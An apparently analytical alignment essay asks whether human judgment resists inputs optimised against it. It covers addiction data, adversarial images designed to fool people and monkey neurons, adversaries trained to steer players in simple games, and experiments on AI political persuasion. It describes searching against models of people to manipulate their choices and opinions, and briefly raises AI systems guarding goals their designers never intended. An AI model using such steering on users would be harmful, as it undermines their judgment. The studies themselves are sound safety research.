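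The defender may say that this defines a person too narrowly. People normally live among others, and someone who asks their sister before signing a contract uses her judgment as part of their own defence. This seems right, and it makes premise 3 more plausible for people with trustworthy friends and time to consult them. It helps less if the same input has already persuaded the friends. A person's neighbours and institutions can also push them towards a terrible judgment, as in Dai's example of Nazism.

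### What the fourth premise needs

Premise 3 is therefore true of some inputs but not others. It is most plausible for familiar dangers that people can see coming and are free to refuse. Even in those cases, premise 4 holds only if the human model correctly predicts the person's response to the dangerous input itself. High average accuracy does not guarantee that, as the image classifiers showed.

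The model also has to include whatever the defence depends on. If a person stays safe by waiting a week and asking their sister, a model that predicts only their immediate verdict leaves the defence out. It also has to predict what the person would say while the defence still works. A reader would refuse the genie's book before opening it but endorse it after finishing it, so an accurate model of the reader after finishing would predict the endorsement, and making the model more accurate would not change that.

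The refusal must then affect what the AI system does. A person who distrusts a book can choose not to open it, but a model that scores plans may be unable to reject a plan without evaluating it unless its designers add that ability.

Finally, the person has to have the defence. Cyberbyte argued that an AI aligned with Dai, who worries about corruption, would take care not to corrupt anyone. Dai replied that not everyone has thought of the problem or worries about it as much, and that an AI designed to match a less worried person might make little effort to prevent it. A comment under *Just Imitate Humans?*, a discussion of building AI systems that imitate people, raises a similar worry that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case accurate imitations of them would not be safe either.

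## How people resist addictive drugs and technologies

Addictive drugs are the best-documented case in which people recognise a danger to their values and mostly avoid it, so if people have a defence against dangers they recognise, it should show up here. The defence has at least four parts: people foresee what a drug would do to them, use reasoning to overrule their appetite, bind themselves in advance so that they can't give in later, and learn from what happens to others. Research on drugs and phones gives some idea of how well each part works, and for whom.

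### Refusing something that would feel good

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, explains why people refuse drugs by comparing the brain to an AI system that learns from rewards. Such a system has a reward function, which scores what has just happened, and a value function (in a narrower sense than Dai's), which it learns from past rewards and uses to rate plans before acting. The human reward function scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and it would score heroin very highly. But someone who has never taken heroin has never had that reward, so it has not affected their value function. They rate the plan of taking heroin by what they already care about, and refuse because they don't want to become addicted.

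If people took the drug, the reward would change their value function and make the next dose look better. This part of the defence therefore protects people only by keeping them away from the drug, and doesn't help them resist once they take it. In the comments on the post, Byrnes added that nobody gets hooked on a drug just by understanding deeply how it works. Drugs are an easy case because a person can learn all about heroin and still judge it with the values they had before. Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists is harder, since explaining the novel might convert someone.

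One commenter asked why a mathematician would refuse a pill that made them feel they had solved a famous problem. Byrnes answered that people mostly want the things that have led to reward in the past, such as working something out or being admired by people who matter to them, rather than the feeling itself. A pill that supplied only the feeling would therefore seem to the mathematician like cocaine. A pill that led to a real discovery and real admiration, though for other work, might well tempt them. If Byrnes is right, this defence protects people from things they see as counterfeit but is much weaker against a product that seems to offer the real thing.

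The same commenter doubted that a person's own learning could explain all of this. Nobody can learn from a fatal mistake, so the commenter thought caution about such mistakes must come from evolution and culture. Byrnes agreed that people learn a great deal from their culture, but thought they copy it because doing so feels right. On either view, few people learn to fear heroin by trying it. They rely on other people's experience, which doesn't yet exist for a new product.

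Byrnes raised the example as a warning about AI. To a programmer who had written the reward function, a person who refuses heroin is a system that isn't pursuing its reward. People even alter their own rewards. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. An AI system might similarly protect goals that its designers never intended.

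### When reasoning and appetite disagree

People's responses to drugs seem to support Shah's view that people can use explicit reasoning to catch mistakes in their quick intuitions. A person may strongly want another drink, but they can work out how it will affect the next day and decide not to have it.

Dai's reply, that intuition and reasoning can err together, applies to drugs as well. A smoker who craves a cigarette can easily find an argument that one more won't matter. Dai added that either one can be so confident that it overrides the other. Even when people feel confused because the two disagree, the safe choice may not be clear. Someone unsure about a drug can decline to take it, but someone unsure which distant future would be best has no equally obvious safe choice.

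Dai thought that explicit reasoning might eventually lead people to the right judgments if they had enough time and friendly people to talk with, though perhaps only the small fraction who are especially good at it. People rarely give that much thought to whether to have a drink or a cigarette.

Dai also asked whether anyone had tried making different kinds of machine learning systems check one another. Shah replied that adversarial images made for one deep network tend to fool networks of other designs, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. Shah thought that methods that classify an image by its similarity to known examples were often more robust, but didn't know whether anyone had combined them with deep networks.

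A second judge is therefore useful only if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Appetite and reasoning have different weaknesses in a sober person deciding whether to try cocaine, because the drug acts on the brain's reward system without giving the person an argument for taking it. Drugs are a poor test of Dai's worry that the check would fail under a stronger search, because such a search could look for inputs that appeal to both judges at once, and nobody selected heroin or tobacco that way.

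### How many users become dependent

Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994), in *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, analysed a survey of 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. They counted people as having been dependent on a drug if they had persistently or repeatedly shown at least three of nine signs, including failed attempts to stop and continued use despite knowing that it was causing problems. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2011) used another national survey to estimate the chance that a user would become dependent at some point. The first two columns of figures in the table give the 1994 estimates, and the last gives the 2011 estimates.

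| Drug | Share of people who had tried it | Share of users who had become dependent | Estimated chance that a user becomes dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 75.6% | 31.9% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 91.5% | 15.4% | 22.7% |
| Cannabis | 46.3% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Cocaine | 16.2% | 16.7% | 20.9% |
| Heroin | 1.5% | 23.1% | not estimated |

The two estimates for tobacco differ partly because dependence can take decades to develop. In the later research, it took about 27 years after first use for half of the cases of nicotine dependence to appear, compared with about four years for cocaine. A survey of people under 55 therefore misses many cases of nicotine dependence.

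More than 98% of people in the survey had never tried heroin, although its illegality and cost must account for some of that avoidance. Resistance was weaker among those who had tried it, nearly a quarter of whom had become dependent. That share is uncertain because only about 120 people, or 1.5% of the sample, had tried heroin. The survey also left out people who were in institutions or had died, so it probably missed some of the worst cases.

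About 24% of the whole population had at some time been dependent on tobacco, compared with 0.4% for heroin. A first cigarette does not seem likely to ruin someone's life, and a smoker can keep a job and a family for decades before becoming ill. People seem to be good at avoiding products that are visibly ruinous, but much worse at avoiding those that do their harm slowly.

Young people are more vulnerable to addiction. In *Prevalence of Substance Use Disorders by Time Since First Substance Use*, Vazquez Martinez summarises an American study of how soon users develop a disorder, meaning use that causes serious impairment or distress. Within a year of first using cannabis, 10.7% of adolescents had a disorder, compared with 6.4% of young adults. After more than three years, the figures were 20.1% and 10.9%. Among young adults in the same study, 30% of heroin users and 25% of methamphetamine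 users had a disorder involving that drug within a year of first use, according to a summary from ISSUP, a society for people who work on substance use.

Drug dependence is also more common among people who are poor or unemployed. In the survey that Anthony's team analysed, the odds of past or present dependence on illegal or misused drugs were 3.3 times as high for people out of work as for those with jobs. The survey can't show how much unemployment contributes to dependence, because addiction can also make people lose their jobs.

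### Heroin in Vietnam and at home

In 1971, two members of the US Congress returned from Vietnam and said that 10% to 15% of American servicemen there were addicted to heroin. President Richard Nixon feared the men would bring the problem home. His new drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, had the military test soldiers' urine before they left Vietnam, and those who tested positive had to go through detoxification, which delayed their return by two weeks. Jaffe also asked the researcher Lee Robins to find out what happened to the men afterwards.

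*Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes how Robins and her colleagues took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who came home in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive that month. They interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months later and checked their answers against urine tests and army records. In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used opiates heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for at least two days. After returning, 10% used heroin at least once, but just under 1% became addicted again.

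That is about one in 20 of the men who had been dependent in Vietnam. Doctors found this hard to believe, because more than 90% of the heroin addicts treated in the United States relapsed within a year. The comparison is not quite fair, since people who can stop by themselves seldom seek treatment. The few veterans who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other patients.

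The men's surroundings had changed. In Vietnam, heroin was about 90% pure and cost about $6 a day, and most users smoked it. At home it was less than 10% pure and cost $20 a bag, so injecting was the most efficient way to take it. Most veterans said they could easily have found some. They said they didn't use it because they feared addiction, illness and arrest, and because their friends and family strongly disapproved.

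About a fifth of the men became addicted in Vietnam, many of them 19 or 20 years old, bored and homesick. After they returned home, nine in ten of the men avoided heroin, and most of those who tried it again did not become addicted in the first year. Their deeper values probably hadn't changed much on the journey. Much of their protection evidently came from prices, laws and families, and these protections were weak in the place where the army had sent them.

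Part of the recovery may have been a switch from heroin to alcohol. Heavy drinking rose as heroin use fell, and three years after their return more than a third of the veterans had a major problem with alcohol. These problems were especially common among those who had used heroin in Vietnam. Alcohol was legal, easy to buy and far more acceptable to their families than heroin.

Still, the study is good evidence that a drug's effect on what people want can be reversed. Recovery is usually slower for heroin users who stay in their usual surroundings. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* reports on a group of heroin-dependent Australians, of whom 98.7% had used the drug in the month before the research began. 18 to 20 years later, the share had fallen to 24.4%, and nearly all of the decline came in the first 11 years.

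### Phones and self-binding

Phones make self-binding easier to study because software can record how people use them and enforce the limits they set. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded their use of social media, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could use the app to set daily time limits. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't immediately override a limit they had reached.

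Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% of the group set limits that actually restricted them and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they had expected to stick to their plans without them.

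The economists also paid some participants, again chosen at random, $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day. Three to six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so part of the original use had been habit. Giving in today therefore makes it harder to hold back tomorrow. Using a mathematical model that accounts for this, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people with no self-control problems would use the apps for 48 minutes (31%) less per day.

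The estimate treats the amount of use people would choose in advance as the correct amount. It also assumes that the time limits removed self-control problems entirely. If they removed only some, the true figure is higher. The experiment took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the volunteers were not typical Americans, though reweighting the results to match the population made the estimate larger.

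Poor foresight explains little of the overuse. The control group underestimated its use over the following weeks by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. Participants also predicted correctly that the payments would leave them with a weaker habit. Yet those who knew the payments were coming did little to cut down beforehand, although doing so would have made the later cuts easier. They understood the habit but didn't take it into account when they picked up their phones. Participants overused their phones mostly because they failed to resist them when exposed to them, and the limits partly made up for this.

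Participants varied widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the experiment, reports that poor self-control added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It also warns that short-video feeds have grown enormously since 2020 and may be among the most engaging features of social media.

Bao (2026) offers an explanation of why short videos are so hard to stop watching. Bao, an economist at Princeton, studied an American app that sells dramas in episodes of about a minute, and inferred how much viewers had planned to watch from the payment options they chose. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), paying users watched 82.1% more than they intended. Each temptation lasted 11.2 minutes on average. Someone who has just finished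 a one-minute video is therefore still tempted when deciding whether to watch another, and each new video renews the temptation. Someone choosing a two-hour film decides only once, and the temptation passes long before the film ends.

Watching 82.1% more than intended means about 45% of the viewing was unplanned, compared with the 31% that Allcott's team attributed to poor self-control. The two studies differ in their methods and users, and people who pay for such an app are probably keener than most. But Bao's explanation suggests a designer can weaken people's resistance just by cutting the same material into smaller pieces. In Bao's model, longer units, default limits and breaks all leave viewers better off in the long run.

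Limits work less well when people have to enforce them on their own. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes studies in which researchers asked young adults to cut their social media use sharply. Most struggled, and those who succeeded reported no greater improvement in well-being than people who carried on as usual. In the experiment by Allcott's team, by contrast, participants chose their own limits and the phone blocked the app.

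Heavy use may also damage the foresight that self-binding depends on. Petrova (2026), in *Study links short-form video addiction to a decline in teenagers’ academic coping*, reports that high-school students who watched compulsively tended to think less far ahead. This doesn't show that the videos are the cause, since teenagers who think less about the future may watch more. But if the videos are partly to blame, the people who most need self-binding will be the least likely to attempt it.

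### The time that custom and law take

Social defences are usually the slowest to develop. The drug company Bayer began selling heroin as a medicine in 1898, and the United States did not effectively ban it until 1924. Machine-made cigarettes spread from the 1880s, but the US Surgeon General's report linking smoking to lung cancer came out in 1964. Jaffe's testing programme for soldiers took only months, but the army controlled when its men could go home, so it could test them all and delay anyone who failed. Few other institutions have that much power over the people they protect.

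Facebook opened in 2004. In 2019 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban features such as endless scrolling and to limit people to 30 minutes of social media a day unless they chose otherwise, but it didn't become law. In March 2026, in a case that Allcott and colleagues call a landmark, Meta and Google were found liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. By then more than 5 billion people were using social media. Any rules for social media will have to help people who already use it every day, unlike heroin laws, which mostly protect people who have never tried the drug.

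People who recognise the problem can't always act on it alone. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) describes an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues with American college students, many of whom used platforms they wished didn't exist. This isn't necessarily weakness of will, because a student who quits while all their friends stay may lose touch with them. Using the platform can therefore be sensible even for someone who would prefer that nobody did. A personal time limit wouldn't solve that problem, but a rule that applied to everyone might.

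Sellers also adapt. The essay *Lotuses and Loot Boxes* distinguishes addiction, which can happen without anyone intending it, from exploitation, in which someone profits by getting another person hooked. Its example is the loot box, a paid prize draw inside a video game. The essay suggests that many players would never have started if they had known they would spend $1,000 and six months on the game. People who are only distracting themselves may be safe once they notice they have lost sight of their goals, but noticing is less likely to be enough when a company is working to keep them playing. The essay gives no data for this, though it fits Bao's finding that viewers exceed their plans on an app that sells one-minute episodes.

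Allcott and colleagues point out that the standard American manual of mental disorders lists gambling disorder as an addiction but not social media addiction. A gambler who seeks help can therefore get a recognised diagnosis, while specialists still disagree about how to define social media addiction.

AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, would test a different part of the defence. Byrnes suggested in the comments that many people dislike the idea of winning admiration under false pretences, just as the mathematician dislikes that of a false discovery. That might put them off a companion they regarded as a fake friend, but it would not protect someone who believed the affection was real. Byrnes also thought that people stop getting much reward from the admiration of someone who will admire them whatever they do. If so, a companion that constantly flatters its user may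 become boring. A company could get round this by making the companion harder to please.

### The many users who live well

Most people who try these products do not come to serious harm. *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders* reports that about 296 million people worldwide used drugs other than alcohol and tobacco in 2021, and that an estimated 39.5 million had a drug use disorder. That is about 13%. In the experiment by Allcott's team, most participants said that their phones made their lives better, while 19% said worse. The team estimates that poor self-control over social media costs about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cites estimates of $50 billion to over $300 billion for the value that users get from individual platforms.

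People's resistance to addictive drugs is a serious objection to Dai's suggestion that people behave sensibly only in a small range of possible inputs. Cocaine is powerful and evolution did not prepare people for it, yet roughly four in five users never become dependent on it. Many people who do become dependent on a drug later recover. People's values appear much sturdier than Dai suggests, at least against chemicals.

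The money figures are weaker evidence. Economists usually measure a platform's value to its users by how much they would need to be paid to give it up, and a person who is hooked will ask for more. The students who wish their platforms did not exist might also demand payment to quit while everyone else stayed. Their answers would add to the platform's measured value, even though they would be happier if it closed.

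The data on drugs are also weak evidence about inputs tailored to one person. The 13% figure describes how a varied population responds to a fairly fixed set of drugs, and people who are safe from those drugs might not be safe from a product chosen for them.

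## Experiments that use models to find inputs that fool people

Nobody can calculate how each pixel of a picture affects a person's answer, but researchers can calculate this for a model, use it to alter a picture so that it fools the model, and then show the altered picture to people. If it fools people too, a search on the model has found a human weakness. Most of these experiments use pictures, and the one that comes closest to testing decisions uses simple games played for a few cents.

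### Glimpses and longer looks

In 2018 most researchers thought that adversarial changes to pictures had no effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), using ten image-recognition networks. A change that fools several networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen, and the team hoped the same would be true of people. They gave the networks a first stage that blurred the edges of the picture, as the human eye does, and then searched for changes that would make all ten mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. The changes were as large as 32 of the 255 brightness levels. People could notice them, but with time to look they still saw a cat.

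The researchers showed 38 people each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. The participants then pressed a button to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. For comparison, the researchers flipped the change upside down and added it to other copies of the pictures. A flipped change is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture, and it altered the answers of two test networks less than 1.5% of the time. People were less accurate when the change was the right way up. Of the 35 who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse with the upright change than with the flipped one.

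The change might have caused mistakes just by degrading the picture, so Elsayed's team also ran trials in which both answers were wrong. For instance, they might show an aeroplane and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the category the change was aimed at more often than chance, and the effect was clearest when they answered quickly.

The altered pictures generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and colleagues gave two possible explanations. The brain has many feedback connections that their networks lacked, and these may make people more robust when they have time to use them. Or people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to pictures that can't be found using such networks. The second explanation matters for the dilemma because it means a failed attack may reflect a poor model of people rather than human robustness.

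*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a brief-viewing experiment with the same design and number of participants as the earlier one. The changes raised people's error rate by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped versions. The team then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller, between 2 and 16 brightness levels.

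In one of the untimed experiments, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same picture. For example, one copy of a picture of a vase might be altered to make networks answer "cat" and the other to make them answer "truck". The researchers asked which copy looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Neither copy looked like a cat or a truck, and according to Google DeepMind (2024), participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. With changes of only 2 levels, they chose the copy altered towards the category they were asked about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Across all four sizes of change, the average was between 55% and 57%. A preference for the sharper or less distorted copy can't explain these results, because people's answers to the two questions about the same pair differed.

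Two more experiments of this kind, with 389 and 396 people, also found small but reliable effects. Machines were far more susceptible. A network that was not used to design the 2-level changes chose the favoured copy 85.3% of the time.

The effect on people appears only when they have almost no other basis for choosing. People made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them what a single altered picture showed, even with changes of 16 levels. A small bias could still matter if very many people faced a close choice. If a million people would otherwise split evenly between two options, and the share choosing one rose from 50% to 52%, 20,000 more people would choose it.

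### Networks trained to resist attack

Networks made robust by adversarial training produced much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used these networks to design changes to pictures and tested them on 119 people recruited online. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine kinds of animal.

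The researchers limited the total size of the change, in the main tests to the equivalent of moving every colour value by about 20 of 255 levels, though the search could concentrate the change in part of the picture. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by more than four times as much, and random changes of this size do not stop people from recognising what a picture shows. With changes designed using a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

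Changes designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect at the same size, and nor did blending in a real photograph of the target animal up to the same limit. Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds. People were still harder to disrupt than machines, needing a change about twice as large as a second robust network did.

This supports the second explanation from 2018, at least in part. People had looked almost immune to small changes because researchers had been searching with networks that were poor models of human vision. With a better model, they found changes that worked on most people most of the time. They found such changes for almost any starting picture, including photographs from social media.

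It is less clear that the people were wrong. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the label of the original photograph. But suppose the changes add so many features of a dog to a picture of a frog that people see a dog however long they look. If the standard is the person's own verdict after reflection, the picture is not adversarial, and the changes are just an efficient way of drawing a dog. The pictures from 2018 are clearer cases of error because people saw the right animal when they had more time. The later pictures were shown for at most 800 milliseconds, which is too short to tell whether people would change their answers on reflection.

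### Whether people see what the machines see

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures known to fool machines and asked them to guess the machine's answer. The pictures included collages of shapes, patches that look like television static, and altered photographs. People's guesses reliably matched the machine's answers across many kinds of picture. The researchers concluded that people and machines rely on some of the same features, and that human intuition is a good guide to how a machine will classify an image.

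Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the result depended heavily on which answers people could choose from. An image network typically picks from 1,000 categories, while participants see only a few. One picture contained a fluorescent orange curve, which a network confidently labelled a volcano. A person offered "volcano" alongside categories that look nothing like the curve may choose "volcano" by elimination. Dujmović and colleagues therefore offered "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano", all of which resemble the curve in some way. With choices like these and more carefully chosen pictures, participants' agreement with the network fell close to chance.

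The criticism seems right about these particular pictures, many of which do not look like anything. People can also guess how a machine would label a picture without being fooled by it. Veerabadran's team avoided the problem with the answer options by asking opposite questions about the same pair of pictures, and still found a little agreement between people and machines.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compare robust networks with people in a more demanding test. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two of four top robust networks confidently labelled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures. Each network matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time,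 while the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

The two networks disagreed about every picture, so each answer had to match exactly one of them, and the average over all four networks had to be 50%. A network that shared people's categories would have scored higher than its rivals, and none of the four did. The same team's test of 17 other robust networks had no such fixed average, because the search had not targeted them. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants' answers matched one another's 81.3% of the time. Networks that scored higher on standard tests of robustness did not match people's answers more often.

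Robust networks therefore share some of people's weak points, as Gaziv's team found, but also have many that people don't share. No one knows yet whether individuals have weak points of their own. As Reznik and colleagues note, searching for inputs that fool one particular observer is hard, so any such weak points could have stayed hidden. All the experiments with people described so far used changes meant to work on anyone, so we can learn little from them about an attack fitted to one person.

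### Searching against a living brain

Experiments on monkeys come closer to an attack tailored to one individual, because researchers can record the animal's neurons and adjust the search to them. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area that helps monkeys recognise objects. They built a model of these sites from an adversarially robust network, used it to design small changes to pictures, and showed the monkey each original and altered picture for 100 milliseconds. After each day, they retrained the model on the new recordings and designed new changes. These changes altered the neurons' responses significantly more than random noise or blending in a different picture did, and the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth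 days.

Those smallest changes were smaller than turning a single pixel from black to white. Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, but units in robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The neurons may be more sensitive than these results suggest, because the researchers knew exactly how the networks worked but had only an approximate model of the monkey. With somewhat larger changes, they could make a site respond more strongly to a picture from its least preferred category than it normally did to its favourite.

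Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, objected that a monkey's recognition of objects can be robust even if its individual neurons are easily disturbed. The brain may recognise an object from the pattern across a large population of neurons, in which case disturbing a few would not change what the monkey sees. They assumed that the pictures had not fooled the monkey, and the experiment did not show otherwise. Their objection limits what can be concluded from the neurons' responses alone, but the experiments on people by Gaziv's team show that small changes to a picture can alter recognition too.

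A follow-up, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), achieved finer control. It used a model to design subtle changes to pictures that would raise activity at chosen recording sites in three monkeys' brains and leave the other sites alone, typically working with about ten sites at a time. One site that normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second averaged 514 with the altered pictures. The intended effects were on average about two and a half times as large as the side effects. The effects were weaker and less precise than the model predicted, so the model was still an imperfect copy of the brain.

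According to the model, each picture would also need its own change, so a defence based on detecting a single pattern would probably miss such changes.

A model's accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't reliably indicate how well it can find these inputs. A 2025 conference abstract, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compares an ordinary network with a robust one. The two networks predicted monkey neurons' responses to natural pictures almost equally well, but differed dramatically when researchers used them to control those neurons. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, some models that can't design effective pictures can still predict which pictures designed with other models will work.

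### Steering choices in simple games

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) applied the same idea to choices. First, people play a game under ordinary conditions, and the researchers train a small network to predict each player's next move from the moves and rewards so far. The researchers then train a second program, the adversary, to play against this network. The adversary controls part of the game, such as which moves earn a reward, and scores points whenever the network does what the researchers want. It trains against the network because it needs far more practice games than people could play.

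In the last stage, the adversary plays against new people. In two of the three games, the imitation network takes in each person's moves and keeps a running summary of what they have experienced, which the adversary uses to choose its next move.

| Game | People the network learned from | New people tested | What the adversary controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Which choices would earn a reward | 70% of choices went to the target square, against 50% if people chose both equally |
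| Pressing a key at one signal but not another | 770 | 139 | The order of the signals | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing money with a partner | 232 | 209 with a selfish adversary, 155 with a fair one | How much the partner paid back | The selfish adversary earned more than a random partner, and the fair one narrowed the gap in earnings |

In the first game, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't give the target square more rewards. But players saw only the result of the square they chose. The adversary first rewarded the target square until the player had settled on it, then assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Some players tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back to the target, and the adversary then placed a reward on the square they had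 just left.

The adversary's success depended on training against a model of people. It got that model to choose the target 76.4% of the time, and real people 70% of the time. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the model of people to choose the target only 58.1% of the time.

The second game left much less room for manipulation. The adversary could only rearrange 350 signals, nine-tenths of which required a key press, and it received no information about how the player was doing. It placed more of the rare signals that required no press towards the end, when people's attention tended to slip. This caused about two extra errors per person. Both the training data and the results excluded people who made 32 or more errors, so the findings apply to fairly attentive players.

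In the investment game, a player received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send any number of them to the partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. The selfish adversary repaid generously at first to win the player's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair adversary also built trust early, but used the larger investments to even out the earnings. The same technique can therefore steer people towards outcomes they might welcome.

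The players' values did not change in these games. They wanted money throughout, but the adversary led them to misjudge how to get it. In the first game, their response was reasonable, since the target square had paid more often when they tried it. Any person or model that learns from experience can be misled by someone who controls that experience. This makes the result less surprising as a finding about human weakness, but it is just as relevant to an AI system that decides what its users see.

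Real players were somewhat harder to steer than the network trained to imitate people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those whose play the network was trained on. They also note that an adversary can push the game into situations that never came up in ordinary play, where the network predicts poorly. They kept their networks very small to limit this problem, and proposed retraining the network on the new data and repeating the process. Guo's team did essentially this with the monkey, and it made the attack much stronger.

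Later work has tried to detect this kind of steering. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) models people's choices with networks of only four units, which are small enough to inspect. It reports that, in the game with two squares, the adversary significantly changed only the tendencies that build up after unrewarded choices. It proposes using such changes to audit services that control what rewards people receive.

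### From pictures and games to values

These experiments tested only perception and simple choices. No participant judged whether a plan was good, and none of the inputs contained an argument, as a conversation might. The results apply to value judgments only if several further assumptions hold.

For this method to work on values, a model would have to share people's weaknesses about them, at least in the unusual cases that a search reaches. Veerabadran's team thinks image changes that affect networks also affect people because both are sensitive to the same fine statistical patterns in natural pictures. A model trained on what people write and choose might similarly pick up patterns in their value judgments, but the vision experiments can't establish that. They do suggest that the model's quality matters a great deal, since people seemed much less vulnerable when the search used ordinary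 networks than when it used robust ones.

The effect would also have to persist after reflection. A person can look again at a blurry spider, and most important value judgments allow more than 800 milliseconds. But more time helps only if the person can use it to draw on something the input has not already influenced. Players in the game with two squares had many turns to think, and the adversary used those turns to control what they learned.

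Researchers would need a standard for calling the new judgment wrong, such as what the person concludes after a week with accurate information. This standard would take the place of a photograph's label or a record of rewards.

The picture experiments allowed only small changes, because a large enough change really does turn a cat into a dog. Someone searching for a persuasive plan or message could change every word, and this difference suggests greater danger.

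A modest next step would be to test first impressions of people. Elsayed's and Veerabadran's teams both suggested that a politician's photograph could be altered to make them seem more trustworthy, though the later team noted that nobody knew whether this would work. Researchers could design the change on a model of first impressions, use a flipped version of the change as the control, and ask people for their opinion again after they read about the politician's record. If the effect disappeared, that would be evidence that reflection protects judgments of character as it protected people from the 2018 pictures. If it lasted, a search on a model would have changed a judgment much closer to the ones that matter for alignment.

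## Persuasion and AI systems trained to win approval

The experiments with pictures and simple games did not test arguments, the usual way people try to change one another's minds. Since 2025, researchers have had AI systems argue with tens of thousands of people and measured how much those people's opinions changed. Most of the opinions were about government policy. Such opinions are closer to value judgments than naming an animal is, though they also depend heavily on facts.

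### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical condition, participants' agreement with the model's position was 9.4 points higher than that of a control group that had no such conversation.

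The project included a search against a model of how people respond, much like the searches used on pictures. The researchers trained a program on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the program picked the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two openly available models but only about 0.6 points for leading commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' replies varied too little for the selection to matter much. A dozen candidates is a very small search, so the result is a poor guide to what a search through millions would find.

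Tailoring the argument to the person made little difference, adding 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Some models received a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and some also learned from details such as age and party. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment in which 900 people briefly debated a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. But *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported that its advantage over GPT-4 without those details was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The estimated advantage was large, at 48.7% higher odds of agreement, but the experiment was too small to rule out no advantage.

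Both teams used background facts to tailor their arguments. Neither tried many messages on the same person to learn what worked, so attacks fitted to one individual remain untested for arguments, as they do for pictures.

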